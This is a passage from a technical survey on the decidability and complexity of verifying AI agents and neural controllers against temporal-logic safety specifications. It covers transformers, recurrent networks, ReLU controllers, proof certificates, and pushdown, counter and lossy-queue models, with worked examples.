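| Context management | Computational power | Does any input lead to a payment? |
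|---|---|---|
| replace older text with a summary of fixed length | finite automaton | decidable |
| read the text through a moving window and append each new token at the end | Turing machine with memory proportional to the input | undecidable |
| read and write unlimited external memory | Turing machine | undecidable |

The first column of results comes from Cui and colleagues, and the second follows from it. In the middle row, the agent has only finitely many configurations on any given input, so an algorithm can determine whether that input leads to a payment. But no algorithm can determine in general whether some input leads to a payment. An input could be a supposed record of a program's halting run, which the agent can verify using memory proportional to the record's length. If the agent pays exactly when the record is correct, some input leads to a payment exactly when the program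 halts.

Summaries of fixed length keep the problem decidable but limit what the agent can do. Cui and colleagues note that such a system cannot check the addition of two binary numbers of arbitrary length. They add that if the software can run Python programs, the whole system is Turing-complete regardless of the transformer.

### Undecidable without chain of thought

Verification can be impossible even for a transformer that reads one input and gives one answer. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of deciding whether a given transformer accepts any string. A safety check can be posed as this problem by looking for an accepted string that violates the specification. For example, if every key in a message must have a valid value after it, the checker searches for an accepted message in which some key has no valid value after it.

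They prove the problem undecidable for average-hard attention with positional encodings that contain the position i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i. The proof again uses tilings, but on a triangular grid whose rows have 1, 2, 3, … cells. Two layers compute each token's row and column from the encoding, a third compares neighbouring tiles, and a fourth collects the results. The grid can be arbitrarily large, and no algorithm can decide whether a correct tiling exists. The result holds even if the precision grows only logarithmically with input length.

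Whether a transformer accepts at least one string becomes decidable when its arithmetic has fixed width. Sälzer and colleagues show that if a transformer with periodic positional encodings and either softmax or average-hard attention accepts some string, it accepts one of at most exponential length. A longer string contains pieces that one can remove without changing whether the transformer accepts it, if each piece's length is a multiple of the period. The problem is therefore in NEXPTIME.

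In 2024 it was unclear whether undecidability also holds for soft attention. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that it does, even for two attention layers with no masking and no positional encodings. Their transformers can check whether the token counts in a string satisfy a polynomial equation. For example, a transformer can accept exactly the strings in which the number x of requests and the number y of approvals satisfy x² = 2y² + 1. Such a transformer accepts at least one string exactly when its equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich settled Hilbert's tenth problem in 1970 by showing that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has such a solution.

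The network counts occurrences by averaging over the whole input, so each additional token changes the average less. Precision that grows logarithmically with input length is enough to distinguish these averages, but with fixed precision, different counts eventually round to the same number.

Even simple counting takes the policy outside the regular languages, although not every form of counting makes verification undecidable. *Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention* (2023) shows that average-hard attention can recognise every language definable in LTL extended with counting. One such language is the set of transcripts with more approvals than payments. No finite automaton recognises it, so the closed-loop derivation does not apply to an agent that pays exactly when the transcript so far is in this set.

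### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps all its memory in a vector called the hidden state. If the vector contains D numbers of k bits each, there are at most 2^(kD) hidden states, as Bergsträßer and colleagues note. The network is then a finite automaton, and full LTL is decidable if the environment is also finite. With D = 1,000 and k = 16, however, the bound is 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰, a number with 4,817 digits.

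If the hidden state can contain arbitrary rational numbers, emptiness is undecidable. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) presents a proof that stores a string of bits in one number. Starting from p = 0, reading a bit u changes p to (p + u)/2. After the bits 1, 0, 1, the value is 5/8, or 0.101 in binary, with the latest bit first. Each new bit adds a binary digit, so no fixed precision is enough for strings of every length.

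The proof reduces Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable, to emptiness. An instance of the problem is a list of pairs of bit strings, and the question is whether some sequence of these pairs, possibly with repetitions, has first strings that join into the same string as its second strings. A recurrent network can read such a sequence and store the two joined strings as numbers p and q. It then computes (p + 1 − q)/2, which equals 1/2 exactly when p = q. If every string in the list begins with 1, p = q only when the joined strings are equal. An algorithm for emptiness would therefore solve Post's problem.

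Bollig's proof uses hidden units that output max(0, x), which can take infinitely many values. If the units can output only 0 or 1, a network with n of them has at most 2ⁿ hidden states, so emptiness is decidable.

### When finite is still too many

A deployed model has fixed precision and a fixed context window of N tokens. If the agent drops its oldest tokens when the window is full, its next token depends on at most N tokens. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are about Vᴺ possible contexts. If the tools and the rest of the environment also have finitely many states, full LTL is decidable for any type of attention and any positional encoding.

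This finite number can be far too large to use. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the count is:

| Window | Number of full contexts |
|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 10¹⁰ |
| 16 tokens | 10⁸⁰, about the number of atoms in the observable universe |
| 1,000 tokens | 10^5,000 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 10^5,000,000 |

A computer testing a billion contexts per second since the Big Bang would not yet have tested every six-token context. A closed loop may reach only a tiny fraction of the possible contexts, which is why Gross and colleagues could check small language models on grid worlds. But if a user can type any 16 tokens, the loop can reach at least 10⁸⁰ contexts.

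An algorithm can avoid listing every context, but no known method is efficient in all cases. Sälzer and colleagues prove in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that deciding whether a transformer accepts any string within a given length limit is NP-complete when running time is measured against the limit itself. Confirming a proposed violation takes one run of the transformer, but finding one may take exponential time. If the limit is written in binary as part of the input, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, because a few digits can specify a very long string.

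### Open problems

Lin and Barcelo describe the EXPSPACE result as a new challenge for verification. The worst-case complexity is settled, but we don't yet know which algorithms could handle transformers that people actually train. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest adapting symbolic model checking to transformers and looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode the huge counters used in the hardness proof. Bollig asks what a useful specification language for transformers would look like.

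Other problems on Lin and Barcelo's list concern which languages transformers can recognise:

- Nobody has an exact description of the languages that soft attention recognises without a limit on precision. It is not even known whether they include all the languages of unique-hard attention.
- Average-hard attention also lacks a complete description once the model has masking or positional encodings.
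- A simple counting logic may describe everything that transformers can learn from short strings and apply correctly to longer ones, but so far this is only a conjecture.

The hardness results matter less in practice if training rarely produces the transformers used in their proofs. Lin and Barcelo give the example of parity, which is whether a token occurs an even number of times. A soft-attention transformer with positional encodings can compute parity exactly, but training almost never produces one that does. Training may also rarely produce the enormous counters used in the EXPSPACE proof, though Bergsträßer and colleagues describe the experimental evidence on this as mixed.

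## Neural controllers with real-valued states

Neural networks also control pumps, vehicles and robot arms. Such a policy maps real-valued measurements to real-valued outputs, so its closed loop has infinitely many possible states even if every value stays within a small range. In exact arithmetic, no algorithm can decide for every such loop whether it satisfies G ¬bad. Bounded LTL remains decidable if the network and its environment are piecewise linear, meaning they follow a linear rule on each of finitely many regions.

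Each neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces a number v with max(0, v). The networks have one or more hidden layers of these neurons and an output layer that may omit the ReLU. The plant, or environment, determines the next state from the current state and the network's output.

For example, a policy consisting of one neuron could control the pump that fills a water tank. The tank's level x starts between 1 and 2. At each step the pump adds u = max(0, 2 − x), and users draw off an unknown amount d between 0 and 1, so the next level is x + u − d. The specification might be G(x ≤ 4), which means that the tank never overflows.

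### A network that runs a two-counter machine

Schilling and Zimmermann prove that reachability is undecidable even if the plant only copies the control input, P(x, u) = u. They translate any two-counter machine into a network whose three inputs and three outputs represent the line number pc and the counters c₀ and c₁. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary two-counter machine halts. Each pass through the network carries out one instruction, and the plant feeds the result back for the next pass. The policy needs no memory because the plant's state stores the counters.

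The network contains a small subnetwork, or gadget, for each line of the program except STOP. To find out whether line ℓ is the current one, it computes a number a_ℓ that is 1 if pc = ℓ and 0 if pc is any other whole number. One suitable formula is

a_ℓ = max(0, 1 − max(0, pc − ℓ) − max(0, ℓ − pc)).

The gadget for line ℓ can then use these formulas, shown for counter 0:

| Instruction on line ℓ | New c₀ | New pc |
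|---|---|---|
| INC(0) | c₀ + a_ℓ | pc + a_ℓ |
| DEC(0) | max(0, c₀ − a_ℓ) | pc + a_ℓ |
| JZ(0, m) | c₀ | pc + a_ℓ + (m − ℓ − 1)·z, with z = max(0, a_ℓ − c₀) |

If ℓ is not the current line, a_ℓ is 0 and the gadget returns its inputs unchanged. In the last row, z is 1 only if line ℓ is current and counter 0 is zero. When z is 1, the new pc is m.

A program with k lines has k − 1 gadgets, which all run in parallel. While the program runs, one gadget carries out the current instruction and the other k − 2 return copies of the input. The network adds the outputs and subtracts k − 2 copies of the input, which leaves the machine's next configuration. Once the machine reaches STOP, every gadget returns a copy of the input, so the state stops changing.

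Take the program with INC(0) on line 0, JZ(1, 0) on line 1 and STOP on line 2. Here k − 2 = 1, so the network subtracts one copy:

| Round | Input (pc, c₀, c₁) | Gadget for line 0 | Gadget for line 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |

After two rounds the program is back on line 0 with counter 0 raised by one.

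The loop reaches a state with pc = k − 1 exactly when the machine halts. If "bad" means pc = k − 1, an algorithm that could check every such loop against G ¬bad would decide the halting problem. G ¬bad is a Safety LTL formula, so restricting full LTL to Safety LTL doesn't make the problem decidable.

The proof needs a_ℓ to be correct only at whole numbers. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it cannot jump from 0 to 1 at a single point. According to *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025), an earlier undecidability proof for memoryless neural agents failed because it tried to build such a jump out of ReLUs.

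### How small the network can be

The proof works with a network that has six hidden layers, three inputs, three outputs and whole-number weights, and the loop can start from a single state. The layers get wider as the program gets longer, but their width can stay fixed if the starting state varies. Some two-counter machines are universal, meaning that they can run any program encoded in their starting counters, so there is a particular network for which no algorithm can decide which starting states lead to a bad state.

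Schilling and Zimmermann also reduce the six hidden layers to one. They place the layers side by side in a single wide layer, and the loop carries the results from one to the next, so one original round now takes seven. Seven extra numbers, one of them 1 and the others 0, track the position in this cycle. The target set requires the 1 to be back in its starting place, so that no intermediate result counts as a bad state.

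Keeping the state within a bounded range doesn't make the problem decidable either, because a number between 0 and 1 can store any amount of information in its digits. *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* (Bazille, Bournez and colleagues, 2016) studies continuous piecewise-linear maps whose state is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. Reachability is undecidable for these maps when the state has two or more numbers, and a ReLU network can compute any such map.

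When the state is only one number, it was still not known in 2023 whether reachability is decidable. *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (Ghahremani, Kelmendi and Ouaknine, 2023) lists this among the most basic open problems about dynamical systems, even for maps with two linear pieces. Such a map amounts to a loop with one variable and one "if". The paper proves that reachability is decidable for two pieces if the map is injective, meaning that no two states have the same successor. Its maps may jump where the pieces meet, which a ReLU network alone cannot do but a plant can.

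Rounding restores decidability, because a bounded loop has finitely many states if it rounds every number down to a multiple of 2⁻ⁿ at each step. Bazille and colleagues prove that reachability is then PSPACE-complete for two or more numbers, with n written in unary. This result applies to a simulation that rounds in the same way, but not to a real tank, where the water level isn't rounded.

### Which answer a search can confirm

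Computing the loop round by round works for a single starting state, but the tank can start at any level between 1 and 2. Schilling and Zimmermann use Büchi automata to search from infinitely many starting states at once. These automata read numbers as infinite strings of binary digits. When an automaton reads several numbers, each letter contains one digit from each number.

Such an automaton can recognise exactly the pairs of inputs and outputs of a given ReLU network. If another automaton does the same for the plant, combining the two gives an automaton for a full round. Chaining k copies gives an automaton for k rounds, and intersecting it with automata for the starting states and the bad states shows whether a bad state is reachable in exactly k rounds. The search tries k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and works for plants that switch between finitely many linear rules, for example in adaptive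 cruise control. Like the search from a single state, it finds a violation of G ¬bad if one exists but may run forever if the policy is safe.

No search is guaranteed to confirm that a formula of the form G F α is true when it is true, or false when it is false, just as for arbitrary programs. In the network that runs a two-counter machine, the machine never halts exactly when G F(pc ≤ k − 2) is true, and also exactly when G F(pc ≥ k − 1) is false.

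### Bounded formulas

Hosseini and colleagues use LTL whose atomic propositions are linear inequalities, such as x ≤ 4 or 2x − y ≤ 1. Their closed loops can contain several agents with memory, each seeing only part of the state, and an environment that can respond in many ways. They assume that linear inequalities, joined by "and" and "or", describe the networks, the environment and the starting states.

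Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which solves linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, can decide formulas of bounded LTL. A ReLU, y = max(0, v), needs one extra variable δ that is 0 or 1. If δ = 1, then y = v and v ≥ 0; if δ = 0, then y = 0 and v ≤ 0. A formula about the next t steps needs one copy of the variables for each step, so the problem stays finite.

For two steps of the tank, the table compares the exact levels with those from interval arithmetic, which tracks only a lower and an upper bound for each number:

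| Step | Level from interval arithmetic | Water added next, from interval arithmetic | Exact level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| 1 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 2 | −1 to 5 | not needed | 1 to 2 |

Suppose the formula is X X(x ≤ 4). Interval arithmetic can't confirm it, because it treats the level and the pump's output as independent, although the pump adds nothing to a full tank, and so gives an upper bound of 5 on the level after two steps. MILP accounts for how the pump's output depends on the level and finds that the highest possible level after two steps is 2.

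Interval arithmetic can still speed up the exact calculation, through a technique called adaptive splitting. At step 0 the level is at most 2, so 2 − x is never negative and the ReLU has no effect. The program can therefore replace u by 2 − x and drop δ. The next level is then x + (2 − x) − d = 2 − d, which lies between 1 and 2, so the same simplification applies at the next step.

The published decidability proof checks each atomic statement about a future step separately and then combines the results with "and", "or" and "not". This method can fail when the loop has several traces. In the tank, X(x ≤ 1.5) ∨ X(x ≥ 1.5) holds on every trace, but neither half holds on all of them. The theorem is still true, because the negation of the whole formula can be encoded in one MILP problem.

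Checking can still be computationally hard. Bazille and colleagues prove that, for piecewise-linear maps on two or more numbers, reachability within T rounds is NP-complete when T is written in unary.

### Unrolling, lassos and invariants

Hosseini and colleagues show that checking unbounded formulas is undecidable because recurrent networks can simulate Turing machines. They therefore offer three procedures that may return "unknown". The first, unrolling, checks bounded versions of the formula. The second searches for a lasso, a trace that returns to an earlier state and can then repeat the cycle forever. The third searches for an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and that the system can never leave.

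The table lists the answers that each procedure can confirm if it solves the constraints exactly.

| Procedure | G φ | F φ | φ U ψ | φ R ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unrolling | false | true | true or false | true or false |
| lasso search | neither | false | false | neither |
| inductive invariant | true | false | false | true |

If the procedures use interval arithmetic, they can confirm that a specification holds on all traces but cannot prove that it fails. An apparent violation or lasso may come from a state that the control loop never reaches.

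In the tank, the levels from 1 to 2 form an inductive invariant, which proves G(x ≤ 4). A lasso refutes F(x ≤ 1.5), because if the level is 2 and nobody draws water, it stays at 2 forever.

None of the three procedures is complete for every entry in its row:

- **Unrolling** always finds a violation of G φ eventually, but it can fail to confirm F φ. Suppose a controller doubles the level at each step up to a maximum of 1, starting anywhere from 0 to 1. Then F(x ≤ 0 ∨ x ≥ 1) holds on every trace, but a trace that starts at 2⁻ⁿ needs n steps. No single deadline covers all starting levels, whereas a finite closed loop always has one.
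- **Lasso search** can miss a violation of F φ. A controller that halves the level at each step, starting from 1, never reaches 0 and never repeats a state.
- **Invariant search** can miss even a simple invariant. One version collects reachable states until no new ones appear. The other starts from all possible states and applies the loop until only states that satisfy φ remain. Both fail for the endless three-line program above, because counter 0 keeps growing and the STOP state always leads to itself. Yet "pc is 0 or 1, and c₁ = 0" is an inductive invariant that proves the program never stops.

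The lasso algorithm, as printed, reports a lasso if some state is reachable at two different steps. With several starting states, this report can be wrong. If x can start at 0 or 1 and grows by one at each step, the value 1 is reachable at steps 0 and 1, but no trace repeats a value. The constraints must require a single trace to return to an earlier state.

### Experiments with neural agents

Hosseini and colleagues tested recurrent networks on four simulated tasks, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per check. They replaced the trigonometric functions in some of the simulated dynamics with piecewise-linear approximations, so verdicts in those cases apply to the approximated dynamics.

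In Cart Pole, a cart must keep a pole upright. The formula has the form G(angle ≤ ε ∧ −1 ≤ position ≤ 1), with ε between π/40 and π/10, and the search went up to nine steps deep. A network with 16 recurrent units violated the formula for all four values of ε, and each check took less than three seconds. A network with two layers of 16 units satisfied it for all four, and each proof took less than 12 seconds.

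A network with one layer of 32 units was harder to check. Proving that the angle never exceeds the strictest limit, π/40, took 41 seconds, but two of the three checks with looser limits ran out of time. Those checks were unnecessary, because the π/40 proof also covers every larger limit.

In Pendulum, the formula F(height ≥ 1 − ε), with ε between 0.01 and 0.15, requires the pendulum to swing up eventually. The networks had 10 units, 20 units or two layers of 10, and the search went 20 steps deep. Three of the twelve checks timed out, and the longest one that finished took 8,626 seconds. Because the pendulum's starting position is uncertain, any negative verdicts are reliable only if the program tests for a lasso on a single trace.

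Lunar Lander tested bounded formulas on a network with two layers of 32 units. Each formula requires the lander's tilt to be less than ε exactly t steps from the start. The ranges below cover three values of ε:

| Steps | Akintunde and colleagues' method (2019) | Hosseini and Lomuscio's method (2023) | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 s | 78–84 s | 50–56 s |
| 10 | timed out | 1,392–2,241 s | 396–553 s |

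Hosseini and colleagues describe the speedup over the 2023 method as around an order of magnitude for larger numbers of steps. At ten steps, it is about fourfold.

The last task, Simple Spread, has two or four agents that must cover landmarks without colliding. One bounded formula requires the first agent to reach a landmark and stay there, and the other requires it to keep returning to one. The running time grew almost exponentially with the time bound, which went up to nine. The paper reports that the "stay" formula holds where the "return" formula fails. With the time bounds used, however, staying implies returning, so the two labels may have been swapped.

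### Training a proof certificate

An inductive invariant proves that something bad never happens, but proving that something good keeps happening also requires a measure of progress. In *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to represent both, which gives a certificate for a full LTL formula.

As in the finite-state check, they combine the system with a Büchi automaton for the negated formula. The certificate consists of a set I of product states and a function V that gives each state in I a rank. In their systems, the ranks are whole numbers with a lowest value. The certificate must meet four conditions:

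1. Every starting state is in I.
2. Every transition from a state in I leads to a state in I.
3. No transition from a state in I raises the rank.
4. Every transition from an accepting state in I lowers the rank.

The rank can fall only finitely many times, so no trace visits accepting states infinitely often. This means the automaton for the negated formula accepts no trace, so the original formula holds.

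For example, suppose a circuit counts up from 0. Signal a is on while the count is below 60, and signal b is on when it reaches 60. To prove a U b, one can set the rank to 61 minus the count while the automaton is waiting for b, and to 0 afterwards. The rank falls at every step of the wait, so the wait must end.

During training, a solver looks for weights that satisfy the conditions on a finite sample of starting states and transitions. A second solver then checks the conditions exactly, for every state and transition. If it finds a counterexample, the method adds it to the sample and trains again. Training mistakes therefore can't produce a false proof if the second solver is correct. The exact check considers only one transition at a time, however long the traces are. *Neural Model Checking* (2024), which presents an earlier version of the method for liveness properties, points out that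 checking a certificate is much simpler than finding one.

Giacobbe and colleagues tested the method on 634 hardware-verification tasks with a limit of five hours each:

| Specification | Tasks | Neural certificates | nuXmv, a conventional model checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| safety | 206 | 190 | 206 |
| liveness | 219 | 192 | 180 |
| both | 209 | 172 | 154 |

These circuits have finitely many states, so LTL is decidable for them and the certificates only save time. LTL is undecidable for neural controllers, but *Verifying Omega-Regular Properties of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Proof Certificates* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses closure certificates to prove LTL and other omega-regular properties of them. The method can prove that a property holds on every trace or, if the environment is noisy, that it holds with probability one.

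A closure certificate, which Murali, Trivedi and Zamani introduced in *Closure Certificates* (2023), is a function T of two states. If f(x) is the state after x, the function must satisfy two conditions for all states x and y:

- T(x, f(x)) ≥ 0.
- If T(f(x), y) ≥ 0, then T(x, y) ≥ 0.

Together they ensure that T(x, y) ≥ 0 whenever the loop can get from x to y. So if T(x, y) is negative for every starting state x and bad state y, the loop can't reach a bad state. For the controller that halves the level, T(x, y) = x − y works. Starting levels are at most 1 and bad levels are at least 2, so T ≤ −1 for every such pair, and the level never becomes bad.

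For other omega-regular properties, T must also fall by at least a fixed amount between visits to accepting states of the automaton for the negated property. T is bounded, so there can be only finitely many such visits. A fixed minimum is necessary because a real number can keep falling forever by smaller and smaller amounts.

Some methods do the check after training without a solver. In *Neural Closure Certificates*, Nadali, Murali and colleagues (2024) work with systems whose equations are unknown. They train on sample points spread over the whole state space and assume a limit on how fast the system's output can change with its input. If the conditions hold at each sample point with enough margin, they also hold at every state in between. This proof depends on the assumed limit being correct. For controllers with known equations, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*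 (2026) explains how to use a specialised neural-network verifier for the check and how to train a controller together with its certificate.

### When no certificate turns up

A failed search for a certificate doesn't show that the specification is false. The certificate network may be too small, or training may not have found the right weights. Giacobbe and colleagues solved 48% of their tasks with linear functions alone, and 87% when they added neurons after the linear functions failed. Nadali and colleagues label the result "inconclusive" if training reaches its iteration limit, then try again with other settings.

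Sometimes no single function of the chosen form is a certificate, but several functions together are. Oumer, Murali and Zamani use several functions to prove properties in *Vector Certificates for ω-regular Specifications* (2026). In *Interpolation-Inspired Closure Certificates* (2026), they use a sequence of functions that covers one-step transitions, then two-step transitions, and so on. Abate (2025) notes in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* that, for many kinds of certificate, researchers have proved only that a system with a certificate meets its specification. Whether every system that meets its specification has a certificate is a newer and less explored question.

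Some neural controllers satisfy G ¬bad even though no ReLU network with rational weights, however large, can serve as a certificate. This follows from Schilling and Zimmermann's theorem that reachability is undecidable. If every controller satisfying G ¬bad had such a certificate, an algorithm could decide reachability by running two searches in parallel. One would list all ReLU networks with rational weights and check each one exactly, which is possible because the certificate conditions involve only one step of a piecewise-linear system. The other would look for a reachable bad state. One of the two searches would always succeed, which would contradict the theorem.

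## Agents with stacks, counters and message queues

Checking can remain decidable even when memory is unbounded. A two-counter machine must be able to raise and lower both its counters and test them for zero, and a closed loop that lacks one of these abilities may be too weak to simulate it. Computer scientists have studied three weaker kinds of memory: a stack, counters without a zero test, and queues that may lose messages. They proved their results for programs and communication protocols, but some agents have control loops with the same structure. An agent that hands a sub-task to another agent and waits for the result uses a stack. An agent with a budget uses a counter, and agents that send each other messages use queues.

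In all three cases, everything outside the stack, counters or queues must be finite. As with agent workflows, the checker therefore has to replace the agent's language model with a finite abstraction, so a "no" may be a false alarm.

### Delegation with return

A pushdown system has finitely many control locations and a stack of symbols. Each rule applies to a particular location and top symbol, which together are called the head. The rule moves the system to a new location and replaces the top symbol with a string of symbols, which may be empty.

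Programs with recursive procedures work this way, and so do some agents that delegate. *Enhancing Open-Domain Task-Solving Capability of LLMs via Autonomous Tool Integration from GitHub* (2023) describes a system in which each agent either acts or passes a sub-task to another agent, which reports back when it finishes. In *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026), Viriyasuthee proves that such a hierarchy is equivalent to a deterministic pushdown automaton if each task has a bounded number of sub-tasks and finitely many possible results. If the depth of delegation is also bounded, the system is finite. If the agent can look up any of its past sub-tasks using an unlimited supply of labels, it can regain the power of a Turing machine.

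Suppose the office agent delegates invoice checks, and each check may delegate another. The stack symbol "task" stands for a running check and "pay" for a payment that waits for one. With the top of the stack on the left, the rules are:

| Location and top symbol | New location and replacement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| active, task | active, task pay | delegate a check and pay when it returns |
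| active, task | active, nothing | the check returns |
| active, task | withdrawn, nothing | the manager revokes permission and the check returns |
| active, pay | active, nothing | pay |

A violation is imminent if the location is "withdrawn" and "pay" is on top of the stack, whatever is below it. There are infinitely many such stacks, but a finite automaton can recognise them by reading the stack from the top. In *Reachability Analysis of Pushdown Automata*, Bouajjani, Esparza and Maler turn this automaton into one that recognises every configuration from which a violation is reachable.

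The automaton has one initial state for each location, "active" and "withdrawn", and an accepting state, "end". At first it can only read "pay" from "withdrawn" to "end" and then any symbols at all. The algorithm adds transitions by a single principle. If a rule replaces γ at location p with the string w at location q, and the automaton can read w from q to some state s, then it gets a transition from p to s that reads γ. In the example:

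1. The third rule replaces "task" with nothing and moves to "withdrawn", so the automaton gets a transition from "active" to "withdrawn" that reads "task".
2. It can now read "task pay" from "active" to "end", so the first rule gives it a transition from "active" to "end" that reads "task".
3. The second and fourth rules add loops at "active" for "task" and "pay". No further transitions follow.

The agent starts at "active" with one task on the stack. The automaton accepts this configuration, so the policy can violate the specification. In one violating run, the agent delegates a check, the manager revokes permission during the check, and the agent pays when the check returns. The algorithm always terminates because it never adds states, and an automaton with n states and m symbols has at most n²·m transitions.

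Full LTL is also decidable. The checker combines the control locations with a Büchi automaton for the negated formula and looks for a head that can recur after visiting an accepting location, without the system touching the stack below the original top symbol. The system can then repeat the same steps forever, even if the stack keeps growing. In the example, the first rule can fire forever without repeating a configuration, but the head (active, task) recurs, which refutes F pay. Every violating trace contains such a head, because at infinitely many moments the stack is at a height it never later drops below, and since there are only finitely many heads, one of them must recur at those moments.

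Bouajjani and colleagues prove that the problem is complete for deterministic exponential time, but can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the system if the formula is fixed. Their atomic propositions depend on the control location. *Model-Checking LTL with Regular Valuations for Pushdown Systems* (Schwoon, Esparza and Kucera, 2001) also allows propositions that a finite automaton can evaluate by reading the stack, so a formula can forbid payments while an audit is anywhere on the stack.

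### Budgets and other counters

A vector addition system with states has a finite set of control states and several counters that hold non-negative whole numbers. Each transition adds or subtracts fixed amounts, and the system cannot take a transition that would make a counter negative. Petri nets, which move tokens between places, are an equivalent model, with one counter for each place. *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Primitive-Recursive in Fixed Dimension* (2019) recommends these systems for modelling discrete resources such as threads or molecules. An agent's budget is another such resource.

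For example, each approval could add one to a counter and each payment subtract one. The agent then never makes more payments than it has received approvals, however many arrive. But it cannot follow a rule such as "send the report only when no approvals are left", because no transition can require a counter to be exactly zero.

Reachability is nevertheless decidable, even for exact counter values. In *Decidability Issues for Petri Nets*, a survey of results up to the 1990s, Esparza and Nielsen (2024) credit Ernst Mayr with the first complete proof, in 1981. The problem's complexity remained open for decades, until *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (2021) and related work settled it. In the worst case, the running time grows like the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. Checking a regular safety property of the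 actions is easier, because the algorithm only has to determine whether the system can reach a control state that marks a violation, with any counter values.

Full LTL is also decidable if the formula refers only to actions or control states. By Dickson's lemma, any infinite sequence of counter vectors contains a vector followed later by one at least as large in every position. A violating trace therefore contains a loop that passes through an accepting state and returns to the same control state with no counter lower than at the start. Conversely, the system can repeat any such loop forever, because higher counters never block a transition.

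An algorithm can search for the loop by reducing the problem to reachability. The system keeps two copies of each counter and freezes one copy at the point where the loop is supposed to begin. At the end of the loop, it lowers both copies together, and the frozen copy can reach zero only if the other copy was at least as large. Javier Esparza gave the first decidability proof in 1994 by a different method, according to *Forward Analysis for WSTS, Part III* (2017). When the propositions are about control states, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, as *Petri Net Reachability Graphs* (2012) notes.

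If the formula can refer to the counters' values, the problem becomes undecidable. The system can imitate a two-counter machine by guessing the result of each zero test. It may guess wrongly, but a formula can detect this. Let *cheat* be true when the system takes the "zero" branch while the counter is above zero. The formula

(¬stop) W cheat

then holds on every trace exactly when the machine never halts. It belongs to Safety LTL, so restricting full LTL to Safety LTL does not help here. A tighter restriction does. Esparza and Nielsen report a decidable fragment that covers specifications whose negation normal form has G as its only temporal operator. G(spent ≤ 100) is one of them, and so is the revocation rule.

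### Queues that lose messages

An agent can send any number of messages before the recipient reads them. A lossy channel system models this with a finite control and one or more queues. A transition can add a message to the end of a queue, remove one from the front, or perform an action. Any message in a queue may vanish at any time. The system has only finitely many kinds of message, so a checker must first sort free text into categories such as "approval" and "revocation".

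In *Verifying Programs with Unreliable Channels*, Abdulla and Jonsson (1996) prove that regular safety properties are decidable for these systems. They run the bad-prefix automaton alongside the system and search backwards from the violated state. The search relies on an ordering in which configuration x is contained in configuration y if both have the same control location and deleting some messages from y's queues gives x's queues. For example, the queue "approval, revocation" is contained in "approval, approval, revocation".

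If a violation is reachable from a configuration x, it is also reachable from every configuration y that contains x, because the extra messages can vanish first. The set of dangerous configurations is therefore upward-closed, meaning it includes every configuration that contains one of its members. The set may be infinite, but the search only has to store its smallest members.

### A search with two messages

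Suppose a manager sends approvals (A) through a lossy queue, may at some point send a revocation (R), and then stops sending. The office agent pays whenever it reads an approval, even if it has already read a revocation. The specification forbids any payment after the agent has read a revocation.

The manager is "open" before sending R and "closed" afterwards, and the agent is "unread" before reading R and "read" afterwards. The system starts at open/unread with an empty queue. If the agent reads an approval in a "read" location, the system moves to "violated".

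To undo the reading of a message, the search puts it back at the front of the queue. To undo the sending of a message, it removes that message from the end if it is there, and otherwise leaves the queue unchanged. Starting from "violated" with an empty queue, it proceeds as follows, with the front of the queue on the left:

1. The agent must have read an approval, so the search adds open/read with A and closed/read with A.
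2. Before that, the agent may have read the revocation, which gives open/unread with RA and closed/unread with RA. At open/read, the manager could also have just sent the A, which gives open/read with an empty queue. This entry replaces open/read with A, because it is smaller.
3. Undoing the reading of R from open/read with an empty queue gives open/unread with R. This entry replaces open/unread with RA.
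4. Every further step gives a configuration that contains one already stored. For example, closed/unread with ARA contains closed/unread with RA. The search stops.

| Location | Queues from which a violation is reachable |
|---|---|
| open/unread | those that contain R |
| closed/unread | those that contain R with an A somewhere after it |
| open/read | all |
| closed/read | those that contain A |
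| violated | all |

The starting configuration, open/unread with an empty queue, is not in the table, so the policy satisfies the specification. The agent doesn't need its own check because the queue keeps messages in order and the manager sends no approvals after the revocation.

A stricter specification could forbid payments from the moment the manager sends the revocation. Reading an approval at closed/unread would then be a violation. Undoing the sending of R from closed/unread with A gives open/unread with A, and then undoing the sending of A gives the starting configuration. This violation can occur even if no message is lost. The manager sends an approval and then a revocation, and the agent reads the approval and pays.

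### Why the search always ends

The search stores a new configuration only if that configuration contains none of those already stored. It can store only finitely many because, by Higman's lemma, any infinite sequence of words over a finite alphabet has a word that is contained in a later one as a subsequence.

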